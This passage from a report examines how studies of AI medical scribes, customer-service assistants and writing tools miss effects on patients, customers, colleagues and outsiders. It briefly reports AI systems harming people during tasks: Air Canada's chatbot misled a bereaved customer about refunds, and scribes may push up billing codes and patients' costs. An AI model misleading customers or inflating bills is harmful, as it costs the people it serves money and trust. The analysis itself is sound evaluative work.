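To find out who is right, researchers would need to know what happened in the visit. They could randomly assign doctors to a scribe, record visits in both groups with patients' consent, and have independent coders choose a level from each recording without knowing what the clinic billed. Suppose the coders put 50 of every 100 visits at level 4 in both groups, while doctors without a scribe billed 40 at that level. If doctors with a scribe billed 50, the scribe ended under-billing. If they billed 60, it replaced under-billing with overbilling of the same size. (The totals could match while individual codes were wrong, so the coders would have to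 compare visit by visit.)

Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare recordings with signed notes, which would supply half of this test. The Wisconsin trial found that billed diagnoses matched the notes better with a scribe, but this can't replace that comparison, because a code can match a wrong note. For hospital diagnoses such as anaemia, auditors could check laboratory values. They could also follow patients to see whether those with newly recorded conditions later fare as badly as others with the same diagnosis.

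A national study at the University of Minnesota should show how much spending changes when health systems adopt scribes. Hannah Neprash, Paige Nong and colleagues are using Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after adoption (McDill, 2026). They plan to measure visits, coding intensity and total spending, and to estimate how much of any increase comes from extra visits and how much from higher coding. The study, funded by the NIHCM Foundation, is due to finish in December 2026. It can improve on the single-site evidence from UCSF, but claims alone won't show whether a higher code was correct.

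### Insurers downgrade the claims

Insurers have begun to act without that evidence. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health has used similar reviews. The UCSF data end six months before Cigna's policy began, so they can't show whether the extra revenue continued after insurers responded this way.

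Other insurers compare a doctor's codes with those of colleagues who have similar patients, or pay less for certain additions to a claim. Doctors have pushed back, and by April 2026 several insurers had paused, delayed or withdrawn their policies, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict automatic downgrading by AI.

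A blanket reduction also affects clinics that never bought a scribe. These clinics tend to be smaller, more rural and independent, and their shorter notes may make a correct level 4 code harder to defend. If the downgrade is wrong, it harms a third party. The reduction can also mislead researchers. Suppose an insurer's new policy costs a rural clinic $5,000, while a hospital with a scribe makes up the same loss through fuller notes. Because of this interference, a study comparing the two would attribute $5,000 of extra revenue to the scribe, even though the hospital earned no more than before.

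A higher billing code immediately raises costs for patients who pay a percentage of the bill or haven't yet reached their deductible, the amount they must pay before insurance starts to contribute. Higher spending also raises everyone's premiums later. In NIHCM Foundation's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash warns that a scribe could turn a preventive visit into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient might find out only when the bill arrives.

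The consultancy PwC expects medical costs in employer plans to rise 9% in 2027 and names AI-enabled documentation as one of the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). The 9% covers every cause of rising costs, so it doesn't estimate how much scribes add.

### One dollar in two sets of accounts

Health systems often count the extra revenue from scribes as a benefit, though it is a cost to insurers. I.M. Matters (2025) reports that a Massachusetts evaluation measured "financial productivity" alongside after-hours work and late notes, and UCSF says the added revenue could help pay for the software.

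The Peterson institute cites a health system that billed $1,004 more per provider per month after adopting a scribe. The figure comes from a report on customers of Suki, a scribe vendor, and is about four times the UCSF estimate. Neprash puts the price of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month. If the price is $400 and the whole increase comes from higher codes for the same care, the money moves like this over a year:

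| Who | Extra billing | Subscription | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health system | +$12,048 | −$4,800 | +$7,248 |
| Insurers and patients | −$12,048 | $0 | −$12,048 |
| Scribe vendor | $0 | +$4,800 | +$4,800 |
| Everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The health system can truthfully report a gain of $7,248, and insurers and patients a loss of $12,048. The scribe's net effect on everyone differs from both figures because the payments between them cancel out. It consists of the doctor's saved time and any change in patients' care, minus the cost of running the software and of disputes over claims. Extra visits are different because insurers and patients pay more but get additional care in return.

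## What do customer-service studies learn about the customer?

Companies that help customers by chat hold more data on the people they serve than most software firms or clinics do. Each conversation leaves a transcript, customers can rate it afterwards, and the company can see whether the same person comes back. Studies of AI in customer service have used all three, so researchers have learned more from them about people other than the tool's user than from most trials of coding assistants or scribes.

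### More chats per hour, about as many solved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of its support agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes. The AI assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and technical documents, and only the agent could see these suggestions.

Agents got access after a three-hour training session, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people led the sessions, and both had other full-time duties, so members of the same team started at different times, in an order managers chose. Before they got the assistant, the agents who eventually received it resolved 2.0 problems per hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. The researchers therefore looked at how each agent's record changed and adjusted for experience, which lowered the estimated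 gain from 24% to 15%. Economists have since used this result in estimates for the whole economy.

| Outcome | Before the assistant | Change with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 (no real change) |
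| Chats in which the customer asks for a manager | About 6% | Down by almost a quarter |
| Newer agents who leave | 25% | About −10 points |

The net promoter score comes from a survey of randomly chosen customers. It is the percentage who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not.

The number of problems resolved per hour is roughly the number of chats per hour multiplied by the share resolved. Almost all of the gain came from more chats, because agents finished each one sooner and handled more at once. The share resolved rose slightly, whereas rushing should have lowered it. A drop from 82% to about 71% would have cancelled out a 15% rise in chats. The slight rise is good evidence that agents did not speed up by leaving more problems unresolved, although only 56% of the monthly records include quality data because the company's subcontractors recorded it unevenly.

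Customers' tone improved substantially. Their average sentiment, which software scored from −1 to 1, rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. But the survey found them no more likely to recommend the agent. The figure for managers counts requests for a manager, because the researchers had no data on how many chats managers took over. The fall in staff turnover is less certain than the other results. Each person leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare agents with their own past, and the company may have favoured people it expected to stay when giving out the tool.

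For the most skilled fifth of agents, problems resolved per hour hardly changed, but the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The company also used its best agents' chats to train the AI, so their weaker replies could eventually worsen the suggestions that everyone sees. There was no sign of this during the study, since agents who started with later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

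### When does a problem count as resolved?

The company used an algorithm to decide which problems its agents had resolved. The algorithm used the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts with the company, so a customer who came back with the same problem could count against the first chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't say what period the algorithm covered or how much weight it gave to a return.

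Suppose a customer returns after two months with the same payroll error. If the algorithm is no longer tracking the case by then, the first chat still counts as resolved and the second may too, so one problem could be recorded as two successes. This would exaggerate the benefit of AI only if it happened more often with the assistant than without it. Customers who give up and pay an accountant may never contact the company again, and the algorithm could easily count their problems as resolved because they didn't return.

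Half of the chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and a mistake on a tax form can take months to surface. By then, it may have cost money for an employee of the small firm who took no part in the chat. The study gives no reason to think the assistant made such mistakes more common, but the outcomes it measured would probably not reveal them.

A return visit also takes up a colleague's time. The company gave each chat to whichever agent was free, so a returning customer would usually reach someone new. If that agent had no AI assistant, the control group would be handling problems that the group with AI had left unsolved, which would make the tool look better than it was.

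### Better ratings, but just as many returns

Repeat contacts are easier to interpret when researchers decide in advance how soon a customer must return to be counted. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted customers who returned with the same problem within three days. They studied Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, which randomly assigned 5,940 fairly new agents to work with or without an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The data also include the four weeks before the experiment, and cover 2.56 million chats in total about matters such as refunds, exchanges and repairs.

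The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Agents used its suggestions in only about one chat in five, so the researchers estimated both the effect of having access to it and the larger effect of using it.

| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 7.8 minutes | −1.1% | −4.1% |
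| Average rating, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that are 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

Customers liked the service more but contacted it again just as often. The estimate of no change in repeat contacts is fairly precise. The data rule out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction from access to the tool, and more than about 1.8 points from using it.

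Ni and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Alibaba's unchanged rules determined what an agent could do about a late parcel or a refused refund, so the assistant could make the conversation quicker and more pleasant without giving the agent anything new to offer. Customers also wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures, which presumably saved them some effort. A study of repeat contacts alone would have missed these benefits, and ratings alone might have suggested that AI was solving more problems.

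Zhang and Narayandas's *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports a year-long experiment in which 138 agents got an AI assistant on different dates. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the assistant helped agents reply 22% faster and with more empathy. But the mood of customers with repeat complaints barely improved, because many of these complaints came from operational faults such as recurring delivery problems. When a chatbot had already failed to help, customers who got a very fast reply suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and a longer delay improved their mood.

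In the Taobao trial, the average also obscured worse results for customers of the best agents. Among the fifth of agents rated highest beforehand, access to AI lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Among the lowest-rated fifth, it raised ratings by 0.81 points and did not change repeat contacts.

Part of the change in ratings may be due to chance. An agent with unusually high ratings one month will tend to slip back the next, with or without AI, and an agent with very low ratings will tend to recover. Comparing top-rated agents who have AI with top-rated agents who don't would remove this effect, and Ni and colleagues describe their analysis that way. But the adjustments they list are for individual agents and calendar days, not for a separate trend in each performance group.

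This objection applies less to the rise in repeat contacts, because the researchers did not use repeat contacts to rank the agents. Most of the extra contacts came within ten minutes of the end of a chat. The top agents who used AI also took longer to reply later in a chat, apparently because they were busy with other customers. Some of the customers who wrote again so soon had probably not finished when the chat ended.

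### Supervising an AI that talks to customers

A few months later, Taobao began letting AI answer some customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent that took on standard problems, while handling other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without it. Only 5.8% of chats were simple enough for the AI.

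The researchers followed both kinds of chat, so they could see whether the AI affected customers who never chatted with it. The table shows the system's effect, with changes in length converted to percentages from the logarithms reported in the paper.

| Outcome | Chats suitable for the AI | Other chats | All chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of chat | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Average rating, 1 to 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |
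| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

Customers whose problems went to the AI were clearly less happy, while those with more complicated problems were slightly happier. With fewer chats to handle from start to finish, workers switched away from the complicated ones less often. In every 100 chats, the 94 that people handled gained about 8.6 rating points in total and the six that went to the AI lost about 2.4, so the overall average alone would have hidden the loss. A study of only the AI's chats would not have found the benefit to customers who were helped by people.

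Wang and colleagues describe the effect on repeat contacts as limited, which is a little too reassuring. For chats suitable for the AI, the 95% interval for the change in the repeat-contact rate runs from a decrease of about 0.6 percentage points to an increase of 5.2. When they grouped the data by hour instead of by day, they estimated a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. The two estimates are nearly the same, but the hourly one is more precise. Together they suggest that the AI probably led a few more customers to contact support again, on top of the roughly 40% who do so anyway.

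The researchers also matched 11,069 AI-started chats with similar chats that a person handled throughout. An algorithm passed a chat to the supervising worker if the problem was beyond the AI or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could step in earlier.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
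| Algorithm passed on a technical problem | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Algorithm passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

Human supervision worked well for technical problems, though it made chats longer, but it worked badly for frustrated customers. After taking over from the AI, workers sent frustrated customers about 8.9 messages each, compared with 10.0 for technical problems, and looked less actively for a solution. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as lost causes. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that only people could handle, while pay for the others depended on volume, according to the paper.

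The result for frustrated customers probably exaggerates the harm from AI. The matching ensured that both groups began in a similar mood, but every customer in that row had become frustrated by the time a worker took over, while many of the matched customers never did. The lower rating in the first row is more striking, because those chats went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in and customers came back no more often than usual, yet they rated the AI almost a point lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked its style.

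### What ratings leave out

Most customers don't leave a rating. On Taobao, they rated about 15% of chats in the first trial and 17% in the second. AI did not noticeably change the response rate in either trial, but customers who left no rating may still have reacted differently from those who did.

In the trial by Ni and colleagues, 15% of customers rated their chats. Before AI access, 35% of those ratings were 1 or 2, which is about 5 unhappy customers in every 100 chats. The true number could be anywhere from 5 to 90, depending on how the other customers felt, though neither extreme is realistic. Access to AI reduced the share of bad ratings by 1.2 points among those who responded, or about 0.18 points across all customers. If dissatisfaction rose by just 0.21 points among the 85% who gave no rating, the overall improvement would disappear. There is no particular reason to expect such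 a rise, but the ratings can't rule it out. Counts of repeat contacts avoid this problem because the company's logs include every customer who returns, whether or not they leave a rating.

Customers usually rate a chat as soon as it ends, when they know whether the agent was polite and quick but often don't yet know whether the advice was right. Wrong advice can even get a higher rating than correct advice if it is what the customer hoped to hear.

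### An error that took months to surface

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case from British Columbia, Canada, a customer relied on an answer that seemed helpful at the time. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after the trip, and a page the chatbot linked to made this clear.

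Moffatt bought the tickets, applied for the money about a week after the chat, and spent months arguing with Air Canada by email. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay. A year later the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

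This Air Canada chat could have counted as a success by the outcomes in the Taobao trials. It was presumably short, and the customer, who had just heard about a discount, might well have rated it highly. A three-day check for repeat contacts would have found nothing. A seven-day check might have caught the refund application, but only if the company had connected the form with the earlier chat. The refusal, the emails and the tribunal's work all came later. The customer lost money because of the error, airline staff spent time on it, and a public tribunal had to hold a hearing.

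In this case, no employee checked the chatbot's answer before the customer saw it. An agent with an AI assistant might have known the rule and corrected the draft, or might have been busy with other customers and sent it anyway. The case is also poor evidence about how accurate current AI is, because the chat took place before the release of ChatGPT and Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its system worked.

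One dispute also does not show how common such errors are, with or without AI, since human agents give wrong advice too. Counting legal cases would badly underestimate the number, because few people would spend 15 months pursuing C$650. A company could learn more from its customers' complaints and refund disputes, but the studies by Brynjolfsson, Ni, Wang and their colleagues report neither.

Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes how the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer-service representatives with AI in 2024, then scaled the system back and returned people to the work because the AI struggled with complex problems. This suggests that the early savings didn't reflect the full effects of the change. But the account gives no figures for complaints or repeat contacts, so it doesn't show how many customers the AI failed.

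### The grid for customer service

The audit grid covers the three largest of these studies. It lists repeat contacts under "Customer" because they show that a customer had to ask again. They usually take up an employee's time too, but none of the three studies reports who handled the second chat or how long it took.

| Study | User | Colleagues | Customer | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
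| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Measured: chats and resolutions per hour, staff turnover | Measured: requests for a manager | Measured: share of chats resolved, sentiment. Self-report only: willingness to recommend the agent | Not reported |
| Ni and colleagues | Measured: chat length, reply time | Not reported | Measured: repeat contacts within three days. Self-report only: ratings | Not reported |
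| Wang and colleagues | Measured: chat length, switching between chats | Not reported | Measured: repeat contacts within seven days, including chats the AI did not handle. Self-report only: ratings | Not reported |

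## Do studies of writing tools count the reader's time?

A customer-support reply usually has one reader, but a memo can have forty. Suppose an AI assistant saves the writer ten minutes, but each of the forty readers needs 15 seconds longer to work out what the memo means. Together, the readers lose the ten minutes the writer gained. If the memo is instead clearer, and each reader saves 15 seconds, the total saving is twenty minutes. A study that times only the writer will record a ten-minute saving in both cases.

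### Press releases that nobody had to use

The best-known experiment on writing tools took place in early 2023. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. The participants included marketers, grant writers and managers, and most said they had done similar work. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task.

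People with ChatGPT took about 17 minutes on the second task, compared with 27 for the control group. Their average grade was also higher, 4.5 compared with 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. The writers who had scored lowest on the first task improved the most, so their readers would presumably have noticed the biggest difference.

Noy and Zhang had three experienced people from the writer's occupation grade each text without knowing whether the writer had access to ChatGPT. The graders were asked to treat the text as something they had come across at work, but they didn't have to send out a press release or carry out an analysis plan. The paper reports their grades but not how long they spent reading.

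The graders' pay also gave them little reason to look for hidden mistakes. They earned a bonus of up to $8 if their grades agreed with other graders' grades for the same texts. This discouraged careless grading, but a grader who spent ten minutes finding an error everyone else had missed, and marked the text down for it, could have received a smaller bonus.

The tasks did not require precise factual accuracy. Noy and Zhang explain that a realistic research task would have needed exhaustive fact-checking, which would have overwhelmed their budget for graders. That was a sensible decision for an experiment, but it left out the work of checking facts. If a writer on the job doesn't do that work, the reader has to do it or risk relying on errors.

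Most participants did little checking. A third of those with access to ChatGPT said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and those who edited longer did not tend to get higher grades. ChatGPT's drafts may already have been good enough, or editing may fix problems these graders weren't looking for. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs, though they thought the tool would often still be worth using. Models have become far more accurate since then, so the 40% saving is now mainly of historical interest.

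### Six months of email at 66 firms

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's data on real office work from a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, for up to six months at each firm. Half the workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from GitHub Copilot, which drafts and summarises text inside programs such as Outlook (email), Word (documents) and Teams (video meetings).

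The table shows the effect of having a licence and the larger estimated effect on people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. "No clear change" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Before Copilot | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Emails opened a week | 158 | −7 | −21 |
| Email threads answered a week | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
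| Hours before replying | 16.4 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents finished a week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Days to finish a document with co-authors | 12.0 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

The trial counted reading time, but only for people in the study's two groups. It measured email time using when someone opened messages, which means that much of the 3.6 hours saved is time the user no longer spends reading other people's emails. The colleagues who wrote those emails got replies about as often and as quickly as before. This is mildly reassuring, because replies would probably have fallen if summaries had led users to overlook messages that needed one.

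The 3.6 hours may overstate how much reading time people saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the experiment, reports that people saved half an hour a week on reading email. Different definitions could explain much of the gap. Dillon and colleagues count the time between two emails as email time if it is under 15 minutes. Someone who used to glance at a message every ten minutes, and now reads them all in one batch, could therefore appear to save hours without reading any faster. Fewer interruptions are a benefit too, and regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

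None of the outcomes measures how long recipients spent on what Copilot users sent them. To protect privacy, the researchers did not see the content of any email or document, so they could not check whether messages had become longer, clearer or less accurate. The closest measure is the time taken to finish a shared document, which fell by three days. But this is elapsed time, which can fall even if a co-author has to spend an extra hour correcting the document.

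One of the comparisons offers a little indirect evidence. If Copilot made emails harder to deal with, people whose close colleagues also had it should have saved less time, because they would receive more of those emails. Regular users with more licensed colleagues saved 3.7 hours a week and the others saved 3.4, which is not a significant difference. The evidence is weak because even in the group with more licences, only 37% of close colleagues had one on average, and regular users could use Copilot to summarise anything long-winded.

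Recipients without Copilot had no such help, and some of them were in the control group, so the trial would have overstated Copilot's benefit if its users' emails took longer to read and understated it if they were clearer. This interference was probably small, because the typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence. It would matter more in a company where everyone has a licence.

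### Putting a price on the reader's side

In September 2025 the *Harvard Business Review* published *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task, such as a polished report with no useful analysis. The article's figures come from Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, which surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. BetterUp sells workplace coaching.

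According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, an infographic about the survey, 40% of the workers had received workslop in the past month. They spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each instance, at a cost of $186 a month. BetterUp estimates the loss at $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 workers.

News reports and some of BetterUp's own pages give the $186 as a cost per employee. The infographic gives it as a cost per *affected* employee, and only this version fits the total:

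$186 × 12 months × 10,000 workers × 40% ≈ $8.9 million

Averaged over everyone, the cost is about $74 a month. The $186 seems to cover more than one instance, since 116 minutes would otherwise be worth $96 an hour. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) cite later work on workslop that puts the time at 3.4 hours a month. At 116 minutes each, that would be nearly two instances a month, and the $186 would work out to a more ordinary $55 an hour.

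The survey deserves credit for asking about recipients at all, but its figures depend on what people remembered and guessed. Few people record how long they spend on a bad slide deck, and an especially irritating one is easier to remember. The researchers calculated the cost from these time estimates and the salaries people gave (Nolan, 2025, *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*).

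Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the question, which asked about work "that you believe is AI-generated" and that was unhelpful, low in quality or apparently careless. A reader may blame AI for a vague report that a person wrote unaided, and may never suspect that AI helped with a good one. Believing that AI was used can also change how people judge a text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some readers who learned that AI had contributed began to doubt the author's expertise and the content.

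Asking senders avoids part of this problem, because they know whether they used AI. In the American survey, 53% admitted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop. BetterUp's *Workslop*, an account of a larger survey that ran until March 2026, reports that 55% of Canadian desk workers said they had sent some. So recipients are probably not imagining workslop, although these answers don't measure how much time it takes from them.

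BetterUp's infographic ends by recommending the company's platform as a way to prevent workslop. This commercial interest doesn't make the survey wrong, and Stanford's involvement adds some credibility. But a company that sells a remedy benefits from a large estimate of the problem, so the lack of a proper comparison for this estimate matters.

### Twenty minutes instead of two hours

Collins objects that the survey doesn't show what recipients would have received without AI. Offices had vague reports and bloated slide decks long before ChatGPT. A colleague who sends a careless AI-generated report might have sent a careless one anyway, and the recipient would have had to fix that too.

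BetterUp has given a figure for this comparison. Its researcher Alex Liebscher told the journalist Katie Jacobs that each instance of workslop took nearly two hours to deal with, about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* makes the same comparison, based on responses from 1,004 workers and an average of 1 hour 51 minutes. It doesn't explain the source of the 20-minute figure, which presumably also comes from what respondents believed.

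If AI is responsible for only those 20 minutes out of 116, the monthly cost per affected worker falls by more than four-fifths:

$186 × 20/116 ≈ $32

BetterUp's headline figure includes all the time a recipient spends on a bad AI-generated document, even the 96 minutes that the company's own comparison implies the recipient would have spent anyway. Subtracting those minutes reduces the estimated yearly loss for an organisation with 10,000 workers from $9 million to about $1.5 million.

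The $32 rests on an assumption of its own, which is that every piece of workslop replaced something the sender would have written without AI. Some of it surely didn't. If a manager sends a 15-page strategy paper only because AI can produce one in five minutes, the recipient would otherwise have spent no time on it, and all 116 minutes count as a cost of AI. Let s be the share of workslop that nobody would have sent without AI. The monthly cost is then:

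$186 × [s + (1 − s) × 20/116]

| Share that exists only because of AI | Monthly cost per affected worker |
| --- | --- |
| None | $32 |
| A quarter | $71 |
| Half | $109 |
| All | $186 |

The survey didn't measure this share, so we have no good basis for choosing a row. Anyone who quotes $186 as the cost of AI is assuming that the last row is correct.

The true figure could also be below $32. Collins points out that the survey asked only about bad AI-generated work, so it missed any document that AI made easier to read. A worker might receive ten AI-assisted documents in a month, of which two take 20 minutes longer to deal with than they would have without AI and eight take five minutes less. The worker would lose no time overall, but would still report two instances of workslop and nearly four hours lost.

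The calculation should also include the sender's time. In BetterUp's later research, 84% of leaders said AI saved them time, 6.5 hours a week on average. That is far more than the 3.4 hours a *month* that recipients reported losing, though both figures are self-reported and come from different people.

BetterUp calls its $9 million estimate a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. Those costs may be real, since about half of recipients thought less of the sender's ability and 32% did not want to work with that person again. A loss of trust could also make readers check the sender's later work more slowly, even when it is good. But adding these costs would not make the estimate a minimum, because it would still include time that people would have lost without AI.

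### Readers in newer experiments

More recent experiments include readers, but mostly as judges. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 people read paragraphs about political questions that others had written with or without AI. The primary outcome was how far each reader's opinion moved. That matters a great deal for political writing, but someone who has to approve a budget also cares how long it takes to find the figure they need.

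*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) shows how a tool can slow the writer down and still help the reader. Ten people wrote replies to hateful posts, with and without an AI assistant in their web browser. The replies took 54% longer to write with the assistant, but other people rated them higher on all five measures of quality. If the researchers had measured only writing time, the assistant would have looked like a failure. Ten writers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ratings don't show whether the replies changed anybody's behaviour.

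People who write with AI also have to read what it suggests. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote short essays with an AI assistant saved only 7.5% of their time on average, apparently because they spent so long evaluating its ideas. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, where people could hand the entire task to ChatGPT, they saved 40%. The smaller saving might be better for readers if it means the writer has thought about the text, but the essay experiment didn't test this.

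Few studies report actual reading times, although one experiment reports them as an expense. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 people to write captions for 20 images each. Three graduate students then spent an average of 54 hours each grading the captions, at a total cost of $6,480. If each student graded all 4,160 captions, they took about 47 seconds per caption. Writing a caption took about 90 seconds, so the three readers together would have spent more time on each one than its writer did.

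Almog and colleagues tested whether people write captions differently when they expect ChatGPT to grade them instead of a person, not whether AI-written captions differ from human ones. People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote captions that were about 10% longer in about 10% less time, and the quality was lower for captions of the same length. Extra length takes the writer little effort, but every human reader has to read it. The study did not report whether the longer captions took the graders more time.

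None of these experiments randomly gave some writers AI and then timed the colleagues who had to use their writing. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that poorly checked AI output shifts burdens to managers, clients and colleagues, as well as to people outside the firm such as judges. That is plausible, but we can't tell from this argument how large those burdens are.

### What recipients say they gain and lose

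Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what they expected of co-workers who share AI-supported work. Among respondents whose written answers were analysed, 18.9% complained that senders who skip checking or editing leave that work to the reader. In one case, a colleague used AI to summarise a document and then asked its writer whether the summary was correct. The colleague saved reading time, but the writer had to check a summary they didn't need.

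Only 4.8% mentioned legitimate ways for AI to extend a colleague's contribution, such as communicating more clearly or picking out the main points of a complicated discussion. People were describing good and bad manners in their own words, and a question about manners tends to bring bad ones to mind. Someone who receives a clear email also has no particular reason to think about how the sender wrote it. The responses therefore don't show that complaints outnumber benefits by four to one.

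The higher grades in Noy and Zhang's experiment are better evidence of a benefit to readers, because the graders judged both good and bad texts and did not know which writers had ChatGPT. Clearer writing probably saves readers time, but a fluent text can also take longer to check, because readers can no longer use poor writing as a sign that the author was careless. To find out which effect is larger, a trial would have to time readers on a task that depends on the text's content, such as making a decision from a report that contains a few errors.

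### Writing tools in the audit grid

The graders in the 2023 experiment are listed under "Colleagues" because they stood in for people who would read the text at work. For the Copilot trial, the entry is how soon colleagues got a reply or a finished document. The only entries for recipients' time come from surveys.

| Study | User | Colleagues | Customer | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
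| Noy and Zhang | Measured: writing time | Measured: blind grades | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dillon and colleagues | Measured: time on email, meetings and documents | Measured: speed of replies, days to finish shared documents | Not reported | Not reported |
| BetterUp and Stanford survey | Self-report only: sending workslop | Self-report only: time spent on workslop, opinion of the sender | Not reported | Not reported |
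| Choudhuri and colleagues | Not reported | Self-report only: complaints about checking, clearer communication | Not reported | Not reported |

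## Who outside the firm pays when writing becomes cheap?

Tailoring a cover letter to a job used to take time, so a tailored letter showed an employer that the applicant had made an effort. Economists call such a letter a signal, because it conveys information by being easier for some people to produce than for others. If AI can tailor a letter for anyone in seconds, a tailored letter no longer shows who is keen or capable. People also write more when writing takes less effort. When twice as many letters, manuscripts or legal briefs arrive for the same number of readers, each one gets less attention or waits longer.

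A trial that gives a tool to some writers and not to others can't detect either effect. A small trial won't change how employers in general judge a good letter. In a trial large enough to change that, employers would discount the control group's letters too, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the loss they share.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the loss of the signal on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for short jobs. Applicants name a price and write a brief proposal that serves as a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal in one click.

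The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they responded to the job description. They also used click records to estimate how long each applicant spent reading the job post and writing. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only about a minute and a half. In the table, a "better-tailored" proposal is one that scores a standard deviation higher. The figures after ChatGPT, except for applications per job, come from late March 2024 onwards.

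| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average score for tailoring | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a better-tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |
| More time spent goes with a higher score | Yes | Yes without the site's AI tool, the reverse with it |
| Higher score predicts a five-star job | Yes | No |

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value a tailored proposal, because applicants who spent longer on one were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see that time directly and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

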